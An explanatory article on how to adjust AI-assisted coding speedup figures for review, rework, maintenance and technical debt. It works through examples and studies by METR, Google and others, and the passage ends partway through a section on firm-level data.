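# Code churn, rework and technical debt in quality-adjusted measures of AI-assisted output

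## What churn, rework and technical debt mean for a speedup figure

A quality-adjusted measure of AI-assisted output estimates how much faster people work with AI after subtracting the time needed to correct and maintain what they produce. Most of these measures concern software. An AI tool can write code in minutes, but a team then has to review it, repair it and keep it running for years. The measures also apply to AI research, much of which consists of writing code and running experiments with it.

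Suppose a developer at an online shop adds a page where customers can download a yearly statement of their purchases. Writing it by hand would take 24 working hours. An AI tool writes it in one hour, so the work looks 24 times faster. Over the next month the developer spends 16 hours on fixes, because the totals are wrong for refunded orders and the page loads too slowly for customers with long histories. The feature has now taken 17 hours. A hand-written version would have had bugs too, and if those took 8 hours to fix, the fair comparison is 32 hours against 17, a speedup of about 1.9.

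The figure of 24 is a gross speedup, which compares time or output with and without AI but leaves out later work. The figure of 1.9 is a first approximation to the net speedup, a more useful measure because it includes review, rework and expected maintenance both with and without AI. The net figure depends heavily on how long the work would have taken by hand. If the developer had needed only one day by hand, plus half a day of fixes, the totals would be 12 hours by hand and 17 with AI, so the tool would have slowed the work down.

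### Terms for changes to code

Most teams keep their code in a version control system, which stores the past states of a project. A commit is a set of changes that a developer records there in one step. A pull request proposes adding one or more commits to the team's shared codebase, and colleagues or automated reviewers usually review it before it is merged, or accepted. A revert undoes a merged change, often because something broke. Researchers also use "revert" for undoing an experimental change, such as a new training method that brought no improvement.

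Churn is the share or amount of recently written code that someone changes or deletes within a stated window, often two weeks. It is easy to compute because it needs only dates and line counts, but these don't show why the code changed. If customers try the statement page in its first week and ask for the newest purchases at the top, the developer may rewrite forty lines, which count as churn even though the change is ordinary, healthy iteration.

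Rework is effort spent correcting or redoing work that the team had treated as finished, prompted by some kind of failure. It is most naturally measured in hours, whereas churn is measured in lines, so the two can differ widely. A developer may spend a whole day tracing a refund error and then fix it by changing one line. If churn is counted over a two-week window, a repair made in week four adds nothing to it.

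Other problems do not show up early. Suppose the AI tool wrote its own routine for calculating sales tax, although the shop already had one. This is duplication, the same logic in more than one place. Both routines give correct answers, and nobody changes either. A year later the tax rules change, the developer updates only one copy, and the statements are wrong. The developer could have prevented this by refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Here, that would have meant deleting the new routine and connecting the page to the old one.

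The duplicate is an example of technical debt, meaning design or code shortcuts that make later changes take more work. The principal is the work needed to remove the shortcut, and the interest is the extra work it adds to other tasks until it is removed. In *Technical Debt*, the software author Martin Fowler (2019) describes a feature that would take four days in a clearly organised program but takes six in a confusing one, and the two extra days are the interest.

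| Event in the life of the statement page | Churn (two-week window) | Rework | Technical debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: the developer reorders the list because customers prefer it | Yes | No | No change |
| Week 1: the team reverts the page and repairs the refund totals | Yes | Yes | No change |
| Week 2: the developer deletes the duplicate tax routine | Yes | No, if the hours already count as repayment of debt | Falls |
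| Week 4: the developer fixes the slow loading | No | Yes | No change |
| The duplicate tax routine stays for a year | No | No, until it causes an error | Interest builds up |

Promptly cleaning up the tax routine raises churn but lowers debt. A team can therefore keep its churn low by neglecting its code, and an analyst who treats low churn as proof of quality will miss the neglect.

### Where the debt metaphor comes from

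The comparison with debt goes back to Ward Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on software that kept accounts for investors in short-term securities. Cunningham's team grew the program from a working prototype and rewrote its mature sections many times, a practice he called consolidation. He warned against skipping this step, because immature code might work well and satisfy the customer, but too much of it would make the program impossible to master. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. He argued that a little debt speeds up development if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite, and that every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest. By contrast, he likened the waterfall method, in which a team works out the whole design before programming, to paying everything up front.

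Cunningham coined the debt metaphor to explain to his boss why the team kept reorganising its product. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, he described the loan as releasing software before the team fully understood the problem. The team repaid it by refactoring the program to reflect what they had learned since, and the interest was the time lost wherever the program did not match their understanding. If a team only ever adds features, he said, the program eventually contains no understanding and all the effort goes into interest. Many programmers later took the metaphor to mean writing sloppy code now and tidying it up afterwards, but Cunningham rejected that reading and said he was never in favour of writing code poorly.

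This original meaning fits AI-written code rather well. A team can merge tidy code that passes every test even though nobody on the team has worked through the problem it solves. On Cunningham's account, that team has taken on technical debt, however good the code is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This describes the condition Cunningham had in mind, though it is only one remark and not a measurement.

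Later writers widened the term. Robert Martin objected that a mess is not a debt and that the word should cover only considered decisions to trade long-term soundness for an early benefit. Fowler (2009), in *Technical Debt Quadrant*, replied that the better test is whether the metaphor helps people think about design problems and explain them to non-technical colleagues. He sorted debt by whether it is prudent or reckless, and by whether the team takes it on deliberately or inadvertently. A team that weighs the consequences and ships early takes on prudent, deliberate debt. A team that goes "quick and dirty" because it thinks it has no time for clean code also takes on debt deliberately, but usually recklessly. A team that doesn't know good design takes on reckless debt inadvertently. Even excellent teams take on prudent, inadvertent debt, since it can take a year of programming to learn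 what the design should have been. Fowler identified this last kind as the debt Cunningham had talked about.

*Technical Debt Prioritization* (2019), a literature review, traces how academic definitions of technical debt moved towards measurable liabilities. In 2013 the software author Steve McConnell defined debt as an approach that is expedient in the short term but makes the same work cost more later than it would now. In 2016 Avgeriou and colleagues called debt an "actual or contingent liability" and confined it to internal qualities of the system, mainly how easily people can maintain and extend it. Under the 2016 definition, the wrong refund totals are a defect and their repair is rework, while the duplicate tax routine is debt. An analyst who keeps this distinction avoids counting the same hours as both rework and debt.

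Technical debt is also contingent. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management (TDM Guide for Practitioners)* (2026) points out that debt is a problem only if someone plans to change the affected part of the system. Fowler likewise thought that debt in rarely changed code might not be worth removing. An estimate of the extra work that debt will cause therefore has to allow for the chance that no one will need to change the affected code.

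As the term "technical debt" widened, it lost precision. *An Analysis of Technical Debt Management Through Resources Allocation Policies* (2016), drawing on earlier work by Kruchten, Nord and Ozkaya, criticized the use of the phrase for any obstacle in selling, building or maintaining software, and found no consensus on which flaws count. *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) adds that financial terms such as principal and interest have mostly served as metaphors rather than models. Two competent analysts can therefore assign quite different debts to the same codebase, so a net speedup that includes debt means little unless the report defines what it counted as debt.

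### Why AI developers report how much AI speeds up their research

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task instead of only suggesting code. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and its tests, reads the errors and tries again. It may then open a pull request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that its own staff copied snippets out of chatbots until 2025, that agents then began to edit whole files, and that by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

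AI companies use these tools in their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and describes possible uses of AI at every stage. Unlike automation elsewhere, this could create a feedback loop in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then speed up the research further. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system designing its own successor without human help, and in its account of mid-2026 said that it had not reached that point.

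Public benchmarks measure what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up a laboratory's work. Anthropic gave this as its reason for publishing internal data, including an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, which it said almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) argued that people need to know how AI drives research inside the laboratories to have a meaningful say in AI's development. OpenAI also warned that the overall pace of progress would probably not rise as fast as its measures of code and experiments.

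OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) tracked several outputs in November, including lines of code changed, research experiments and a capabilities index. Teams later rewrite some of those lines and discard some of those experiments, so both counts are gross figures. The index differs because work that came to nothing does not raise a finished model's score.

Safety commitments are another reason to measure speedup. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The company meets the threshold if capabilities progress reaches, or looks set to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

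### What depends on the figure

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2, and that the evaluation nonprofit METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from that July's models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, an error of a few per cent can determine whether a safety policy treats the threshold as crossed.

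Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in several ways. According to a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessors estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. The finding still led many forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for one, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

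Forecasters also need to know researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective labour. Cotra explains why it can be far larger than the change in the pace of progress. In her model, capability is the product of training compute and the efficiency gains that researchers find. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress requires efficiency gains to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those gains takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she arrives at an uplift of about ten. She calls the number very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report.

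The same model, used to go from uplift to the rate of efficiency gains and without the adjustment for easy ideas, shows roughly how an uncorrected figure affects a forecast. An uplift of 10 implies efficiency gains at √10, or about 3.2, times the old rate. If rework cancels half of the apparent gain, so that the true uplift is 5, the multiple is √5, or about 2.2. The square root reduces the error, but the remaining error compounds in a forecast where each improvement speeds up the next.

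Staff estimates are an unreliable basis for such calculations. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that a survey of employees offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR still accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, because of other evidence.

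Chan and colleagues list government decisions that depend on the real extent of automation: what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the general problem an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. An overstated speedup makes governments more likely to act too early, and an understated one makes them more likely to wait too long.

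A quality-adjusted speedup figure can still be too high or too low. Leaving out the later work that code creates will usually overstate the gain. Treating all churn as waste, or counting repairs to AI-written code but not to hand-written code, will understate it. The remedy is to track finished work and record what goes wrong with it. Chan and colleagues propose measuring the share of AI-generated research outputs that turn out to have defects, broken down by how closely people oversaw the work. They rate this metric the most laborious to collect of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

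## Setting up the calculation: from gross to net speedup

The speedup of 1.9 for the statement page left out the time colleagues spend reviewing the page and the upkeep it will need for years afterwards. A full calculation includes both, per unit of accepted output of equal value:

Net speedup = (authoring + review + rework + expected maintenance without AI) ÷ (authoring + review + rework + expected maintenance with AI)

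Authoring covers everything until the author proposes the change, including writing prompts, steering an agent and discarding its failed attempts. Expected maintenance weights possible later work by its probability, so a one-in-four chance that somebody will have to spend 20 hours adapting the feature adds 5 hours.

### Choices before the arithmetic

The analyst first chooses a unit of output. Lines of code and pull requests are easy to count, but AI changes how much useful work each one contains. Shore (2026) points out in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that software teams produce nothing of a standard size, because features, bugs and planning units all vary. A workable unit is a finished piece of work that passes a stated test, such as a feature that meets the same requirements under the same review rules.

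Another solution is to give everyone the same task. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a ratio of 1.8. Both groups used AI, so this ratio compares two generations of tools and is not a speedup over unaided work.

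The second choice is which comparison without AI to use, since the speedup is measured against unaided work. Random assignment is the most reliable way to get one, but it is becoming harder to arrange. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more developers were declining to join its trials because they did not want to work without AI. The alternatives are records from before the team adopted AI, or an estimate of how long the work would have taken without it.

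The four terms in the formula are human hours, but AI tools also cost money to run. In *ACEM*, El-Ramly (2026) proposes a cost model that adds up model usage, human oversight and infrastructure, with a multiplier for output that people reject and agents have to redo. El-Ramly has not yet tested the model on real projects. He criticizes earlier productivity studies for measuring the effort that AI saves but not the cost of the tools or the long-term maintenance of the code.

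The observation window should be equally long for AI-assisted and hand-written code. AI-assisted code is usually newer, so if an analyst compares everything a team has ever merged, problems have had more time to appear in the hand-written code. The analyst has to estimate anything that happens after the window.

The last choice is whose hours to count, because the person who saves time may not be the one who does the extra work later. After open-source projects adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, their core contributors did 6.5% more reviewing and made 19% fewer commits of their own, according to *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025). Automating the review does not necessarily help. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) found that maintainers had more review work after their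 projects adopted an AI reviewer, because more proposed changes came in. Companies have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that review held back part of the gain from coding agents. A team should therefore add up everyone's hours and ideally show how they divide between authors, reviewers and maintainers.

### A worked example

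The hours below are illustrative. The last column assumes that AI also greatly reduces the hours spent on repairs and upkeep, for instance because agents do most of that work too.

| Hours per unit of output | Without AI | With AI | With AI, cheaper repair and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoring | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Review | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rework | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected maintenance | 5 | 6 | 2 |
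| Total | 20 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Net speedup | – | 1.38 | 2.35 |

The gross speedup, from authoring alone, is 10 ÷ 2.5, or 4, in both AI columns. Most of the drop from 4 to 1.38 occurs because authoring was only half of the original work. If review, rework and maintenance had stayed at 2, 3 and 5 hours, the total with AI would be 12.5 hours and the net speedup 1.6, so poor AI code explains only the small remaining drop from 1.6 to 1.38. Even if the AI tool wrote the code instantly, the 12 hours of review, rework and maintenance would remain and the net speedup would be 1.67. A net figure far below the gross one is therefore not in itself evidence that the code is bad.

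Expected maintenance matters most in this example because it is the largest entry with AI. The table below changes one entry in the middle column at a time.

| Entry with AI | Hours | Net speedup if the entry halves | Net speedup if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoring | 2.5 | 1.51 | 1.18 |
| Review | 2.5 | 1.51 | 1.18 |
| Rework | 3.5 | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| Expected maintenance | 6 | 1.74 | 0.98 |

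If maintenance doubles, the gain disappears. Maintenance is also the entry the team knows least about, since most of that work has not happened yet. A careful analyst would give a range for it and show the net speedup at both ends.

### Charging a cost twice, or to one side only

Suppose a team ships ten features with AI and later has to rewrite two of them. It ends up with ten working features, and the hours spent rewriting already count as rework. An analyst who also lowers the output to eight, because two features had to be rewritten, counts the same failure twice. In the worked example, this would cut the net speedup from 1.38 to 1.10. Lowering the output is correct if the team dropped the two features without replacing them, because then there are only eight features and no replacement hours to count.

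The same applies to measures based on lines of code. An analyst can divide the lines that survived by all the hours worked, as long as surviving replacement lines also count as output.

A different error is to count maintenance only for AI-assisted work, when hand-written code needs it too. In the example, an analyst might compare all 14.5 hours with AI to only the 12 hours of authoring and review without it. The result is 0.83, an apparent slowdown, although the full sums show a gain. Only one of the six hours of maintenance with AI is extra. A team can easily make this mistake if it starts recording repairs only after it adopts AI, because it then has no earlier records for comparison.

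### Tasks that nobody would have done without AI

The equal-value condition is hard to meet because people choose different tasks once they have AI. In a May note, METR (2026) separated three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person could do their pre-AI tasks with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their current tasks would take without AI. Uplift in value compares the value of what they produce in the same working time with and without AI.

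The note gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests, with each document or pull request taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. If the engineer still divides the day evenly, daily output goes from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests. The old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI and now take eight, an uplift of 1.5. The uplift in value lies between these two figures. If value is the square root of the product of the two counts, the uplift is about 1.41.

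Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, put this in general terms. Let t be the time a task takes and x the number of times a person does it, with 0 for before AI and 1 for after:

Uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ ÷ Σ t₁x₀

Uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ ÷ Σ t₁x₁

Both formulas compare old task times with new ones but weight them by different sets of tasks, much as a price index can use last year's shopping basket or this year's. The true gain in value lies between the two results if people divide their time to produce the most value and if doing twice as much of every task would double the value. Neither assumption is reliable. People misjudge how much AI helps them, and METR notes that such errors can even reverse the order of the measures.

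The differences between the measures also grow as AI gets better. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes an hour, the same engineer has an uplift of 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks.

In the extreme case, people use AI for things they would never have done by hand, which Cunningham and his colleagues call Cadillac tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill show in their formal note that when such tasks count at full value, the measured gain can exceed the true one by any factor. One of them began building personal apps when a model became able to produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would have taken him months by hand, so the time saving looks enormous, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him.

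Tasks that would not have been done without AI appear to be common. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic (2025), staff estimated that such tasks made up 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Suppose that a team's tasks would take 100 hours by hand and take 25 with AI, a speedup of 4, and that 27 of the 100 hours belong to tasks nobody would have done without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, considers a scenario in which such extra code is worth 5–20% as much as normal code. At 20%, the output is worth 73 + 5.4 = 78.4 hours and the speedup falls to 3.1. At 5%, it falls to 3.0. Applying a discount therefore matters much more than choosing its exact size.

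Not all of the extra work is trivial, however. The Anthropic staff mentioned documentation, tests and tidying badly structured code, as well as nice-to-have dashboards. Tidying may save at least as much maintenance time as it takes, but if the analyst has already lowered the maintenance entry to reflect this, counting the tidying as output would count the same benefit twice. The time spent reviewing and maintaining a dashboard still counts in full, even if the dashboard is worth little.

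### How the unit moves the answer: two METR studies

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students, and it published the results in May. For speed, METR asked how much longer respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked three questions: how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI.

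The median answer was 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on the question. The same people, describing the same period, thus gave a figure 1.5 to 2 times as high when asked about time. A footnote in the survey report shows how this can happen. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work. The speed measure is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website has little value.

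There are good reasons to doubt the reported levels. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have unusual views on AI. METR's own employees, who knew of earlier findings that developers overestimate their gains, reported the smallest increase in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed a tenfold or greater gain on at least two value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The gap between speed and value is probably more trustworthy than either number, since the same respondents gave both, though METR was surprised that the gap was not larger. All the questions dealt with work around March 2026, so the answers could not reflect maintenance that the work would need later.

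In a February study based on records instead of opinions, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It measured the time spent working with AI by adding up the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, counting each period once even if the person was working with several agents. A language model then read shortened transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same results.

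The model had instructions to credit only net successful output. It gave no credit for requests that failed or that the user abandoned, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. The time people spent on these still counted as time with AI, so the method does subtract rework within a session.

The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR called them a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff were. Part of the problem was that the model's estimates were more often too high than too low, though they were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates used to check them. The model also looked at each session separately, so if someone came back the next day to redo a failed task, it could credit both attempts and count the rework as output.

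Some of the work also had low value. In a sample of eight pull requests by one employee, about three and a half were work the person would not have done without AI, and these made up roughly 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. Valuing them at zero would almost halve that person's time saving, though the sample is very small.

Finally, the transcripts covered only part of the working day. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours, with a time saving factor of 4, and spends another four hours in meetings. Without AI, the day's work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the overall speedup is 2.5. This is the speedup on new tasks. If the researcher used to divide an eight-hour day evenly between coding and meetings, those old tasks would now take 1 + 4 = 5 hours, a speedup of only 1.6. An analyst could report 4, 2.5 or 1.6 for the same researcher, and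 none of these figures includes later maintenance.

Averaging the time-saving ratios of individual tasks gives misleading results when some are extreme, so it is safer to add up the hours first and then divide. One session in the transcripts had a ratio of 196 because the user typed only two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools, which the model estimated would take 13 hours by hand. If AI cuts one ten-hour task to six minutes and leaves another at ten hours, the average of the two ratios is 50.5, but the total falls only from 20 hours to 10.1, a speedup of about 2.

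### Hours, elapsed time and money

An agent can work for hours while its user does something else. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours by hand. With AI it takes one hour of the person's attention, finishes four hours after it starts, and uses $60 of computing. The speedup is 8 in human hours and 2 in elapsed time. If the person's time costs $100 an hour, the cost falls from $800 to $160, a factor of 5. All three figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. It is a mistake to mix them, for instance by adding the agent's four hours to the person's one and reporting a speedup of 1.6, as if an hour of machine time cost as much as an hour of human time.

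The transcripts show how much human hours and machine hours can differ. The employee with the highest time saving, 11.6, had on average 2.3 main agents running at once and sometimes left them alone for one to three hours. The employee with the lowest, 2.1, rarely ran more than one. Human hours are also hard to record when agents run alone, because developers may switch to an unrelated task while they wait.

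For many office tasks, the computing bill is small. El-Ramly cites a typical cost of about $13 per developer per active day for Claude Code, but also cites evidence that the amount of text the model processes can vary by a factor of 30 between runs of the same task. In AI research, computing can make up most of the cost. When METR (2026) set agents to speed up the training of a small language model, experiments accounted for around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A speedup measured in human hours would omit these costs. METR (2026) therefore converts everything to dollars, which it describes as one way to make human and agent spending comparable.

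Converting to money can introduce further errors. Neves, Gama and Garcia (2026), in *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI*, followed six students who spent an academic term building an assistant that helps programmers navigate unfamiliar code. They first calculated that the project would have cost 19.4 times as much without AI. They then found that they had mistakenly priced the AI tool by the amount of text it processed, although the team paid a flat subscription, and had valued the hypothetical professionals' time at wages about 85% above the local level. The corrected costs were $3,005 without AI and $304 with it, a ratio of 9.9.

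The wages account for nearly all of the error, and correcting them alone lowers 19.4 to about 10.3. Neither mistake affects the ratio in hours, which is 329 without AI to 35.2 with it, or 9.3. Whatever the unit, though, the comparison relies on an estimate. The students logged the 35.2 hours as they worked, but the 329 hours were estimated afterwards for work that nobody did. The count also stops at the end of the term, so 9.3 is close to a gross speedup.

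## Counting review, debugging and repair time

Review and early repairs are easier to measure than later maintenance because most of the work happens within days or weeks and leaves records in systems that teams already use. But few of those records are in hours. Review tools count comments and build systems count failures, so an analyst still has to estimate how much time people spent on each one.

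### What the usual records show

Time logs come closest to the data the calculation needs. Developers record when they start and stop a task and whether they were writing, reviewing or debugging. But they forget to make entries and struggle to divide the recorded time when several agents are running at once.

Surveys are cheaper but less reliable. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in Atlassian's yearly survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. The tools improved over that year, so some of the drop may come from higher expectations or a different mix of respondents. Engineering leaders also reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output, so a log that covers only developers would miss those hours.

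| Record | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time log | Hours by person and activity | Forgotten entries, and colleagues who keep no log |
| Review comments | Points that reviewers raise | Time spent reading code that needs no comment |
| Review rounds | How often a change goes back to its author | How much work each revision takes |
| Time to merge | Elapsed time from proposal to acceptance | Whether anyone was working or the change was waiting |
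| Failed builds | Errors when the system compiles and tests the code | Who fixes the error, and how long it takes |
| Reverts | Merged changes that the team undoes | Faults that the team repairs with a new change |

Comment counts are especially misleading when nobody reviews the code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged pull requests by agents in established open-source projects in May and June 2026, and 44.3% had no human reviewer. Such a change has no human comments and merges quickly, so it appears to take little time to review. If it contains a fault, the time spent fixing it appears later as rework.

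Failed builds take less human time than they used to. A failed build interrupts a developer who is working by hand, but an agent can often read the error and fix it while the developer does something else. The failure then uses some computing but little human attention.

Reverts are a clearer sign of faulty code, but they capture only some faults. Teams tend to revert a faulty change soon after the merge, before other code depends on it. If they find the fault later, they usually fix it with a new change, as the developer of the statement page did with the slow loading in week four. Teams may also revert sound code because their plans changed.

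### Google's comparison of AI-generated and human-written changes

Google has some of the most detailed data on review, debugging and repair time. Its systems record, as an author works, whether each piece of a change is typed or comes from an AI tool, so researchers don't have to guess the origin afterwards. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) used these records in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* to study 3.52 million changes that Google's developers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Over that year, the AI-generated share of code with a known origin rose from 29% to almost 69%.

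The comparison of review and reliability covers only C++ changes. For each measure, the table shows the value for AI-generated changes divided by the value for human-written ones.

| Outcome | AI-generated ÷ human-written |
|---|---|
| Review threads the author must resolve before merging | 1.92 |
| All review comments | 1.39 |
| Review rounds | 1.24 |
| Time to merge | 1.19 |
| Attempts to submit the change | 1.07 |
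| Build failures | about 1.3 |
| Memory errors and similar faults that tools detect in running code | about 1.3 |
| Reverts | about 0.9 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that reviewers and automated checks catch the serious errors, and that the main harm from AI-generated code comes from slower-acting problems such as harder maintenance and higher running costs. The low revert rate fits that conclusion. But reverts happen only after a change has passed review, and reviewers raised almost twice as many blocking objections to the AI-generated changes. An analyst who counts fewer reverts as a benefit of AI therefore also has to count the review hours that may have prevented them.

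Automatic warnings about the code give the maintenance argument some support. Compared with human-written code, AI-generated code had 1.39 times the rate of warnings about needless copying and memory use, and 1.15 times the rate of warnings about how parts of a program connect. Warnings about correctness and safety were slightly less common, at 0.94 times the rate. However, warnings are only an indirect sign of maintenance work, since the researchers did not measure the hours people later spent on the code.

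### How much of the extra review comes from larger changes

The ratios for review and reliability are not adjusted for differences between the two groups of changes. The median AI-generated change covered 89 lines in three files, while the median human-written one covered 33 lines in two. AI-generated changes also contained more new code. Reviewers would probably leave more comments on a larger change whoever wrote it.

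Roughly adjusting for length reverses the result. The median AI-generated change is 2.7 times as long, so 1.39 times as many comments is about half as many per line. Blocking threads fall to about 0.7 times as many per line. This calculation mixes ratios of different kinds and assumes that comments rise in proportion to length, so it shows only how much size could matter.

The calculation needs review time per unit of accepted output, which neither the figure per change nor the figure per line quite measures. If review hours in the earlier worked example rise in proportion to comments, an AI-generated change that delivers the same functionality as one human-written change takes 2 × 1.39, or about 2.8, hours to review, and the net speedup is 1.35. If the AI-generated change, which is longer, delivers 2.7 times as much functionality, review takes about 1 hour per unit and the net speedup is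 1.53.

At Google, the extra length of the AI-generated code probably reflects both wordier code and added functionality. The AI-generated code contained about twice as many loops and fewer calls to shared library code, which suggests it sometimes used more lines for the same job. But its functions, the named blocks of code that each do one task, had a median of 11 lines, compared with 15 for the human-written ones, so much of the extra length may be additional functionality.

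Evidence from popular open-source projects also suggests that the size of a pull request matters. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that pull requests by agents needed no more follow-up work per line than those by people. Claude Code's pull requests waited longer for a first review, but they were about eight times the median size of the other groups' pull requests. Developers may have given the agents simpler, better-specified tasks, which would make the agents' code look better than it is.

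The same study found large differences between agents. The odds of a revert ranged from 0.50 times the same baseline for the best agent to 1.31 times for the worst. In a project that normally reverts 2% of its changes, that corresponds to revert rates of about 1% and 2.6%. An average for "AI-generated code" can therefore be badly wrong for a team that uses only one tool.

Google's figures have the same limitation. Tran and colleagues could not separate older models from newer ones, or code completion from agents, and people got better at prompting during the year. The ratios describe a mix of tools from 2025 and early 2026, so a team with current agents should not use them unchanged in its own calculation.

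### Running costs and the feedback experiment

Measures of working time leave out the computing resources that code uses when it runs. Tran and colleagues compared about 6,000 functions containing mostly AI-generated code with about 6,000 mostly human-written functions that had been edited a similar amount. By early 2026, processor use had grown to 1.31 times its starting level for the AI-heavy functions and 1.25 times for the human-written ones, a relative difference of about 5%. Memory use had grown to nearly 1.36 times its starting level for the AI-heavy functions and 1.25 times for the human-written ones, a difference of about 8%. These figures allow for growth in the application as a whole.

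Matching the functions by how much people edited them makes this comparison fairer than the one for review. AI still may not have caused the whole difference, because the AI-heavy functions may have involved more demanding work.

Inefficient code can be expensive even if it raises computing costs by only a small percentage. For a service with a computing bill of $200,000 a year, an extra 5% costs $10,000, as much as 100 hours of work at $100 an hour. More review may not prevent this, since the researchers found no clear correlation between the amount of review and whether inefficient AI-generated code passed it.

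Better instructions may help more. In one experiment, researchers took 50 C++ functions, each with at least one efficiency warning, and deleted their bodies but kept their inputs, outputs and intended logic. A coding agent then rewrote each function three times under each of three prompts. With a basic prompt, its versions averaged 1.26 efficiency warnings per function, close to the 1.28 in the originals. General feedback lowered the average to 1.22, and feedback that named the specific problems lowered it to 1.12, 11% below the basic prompt.

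Specific feedback also raised an efficiency score by 31%, from 0.294 to 0.385. A new version scores 0 if it performs worse than the original, 0.5 if it performs equally well and 1 if it performs better. An average of 0.385 means the agent still made functions worse more often than it improved them. The experiment supports the researchers' view that some of these weaknesses come from poor instructions rather than fixed limits of the models. It did not test whether the feedback saves reviewers time.

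### From more code to more finished software

Review can also delay finished work. Chen and Stratton studied this at software firms that use Jellyfish, a service for analysing the activity of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in the tracking tool Jira, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

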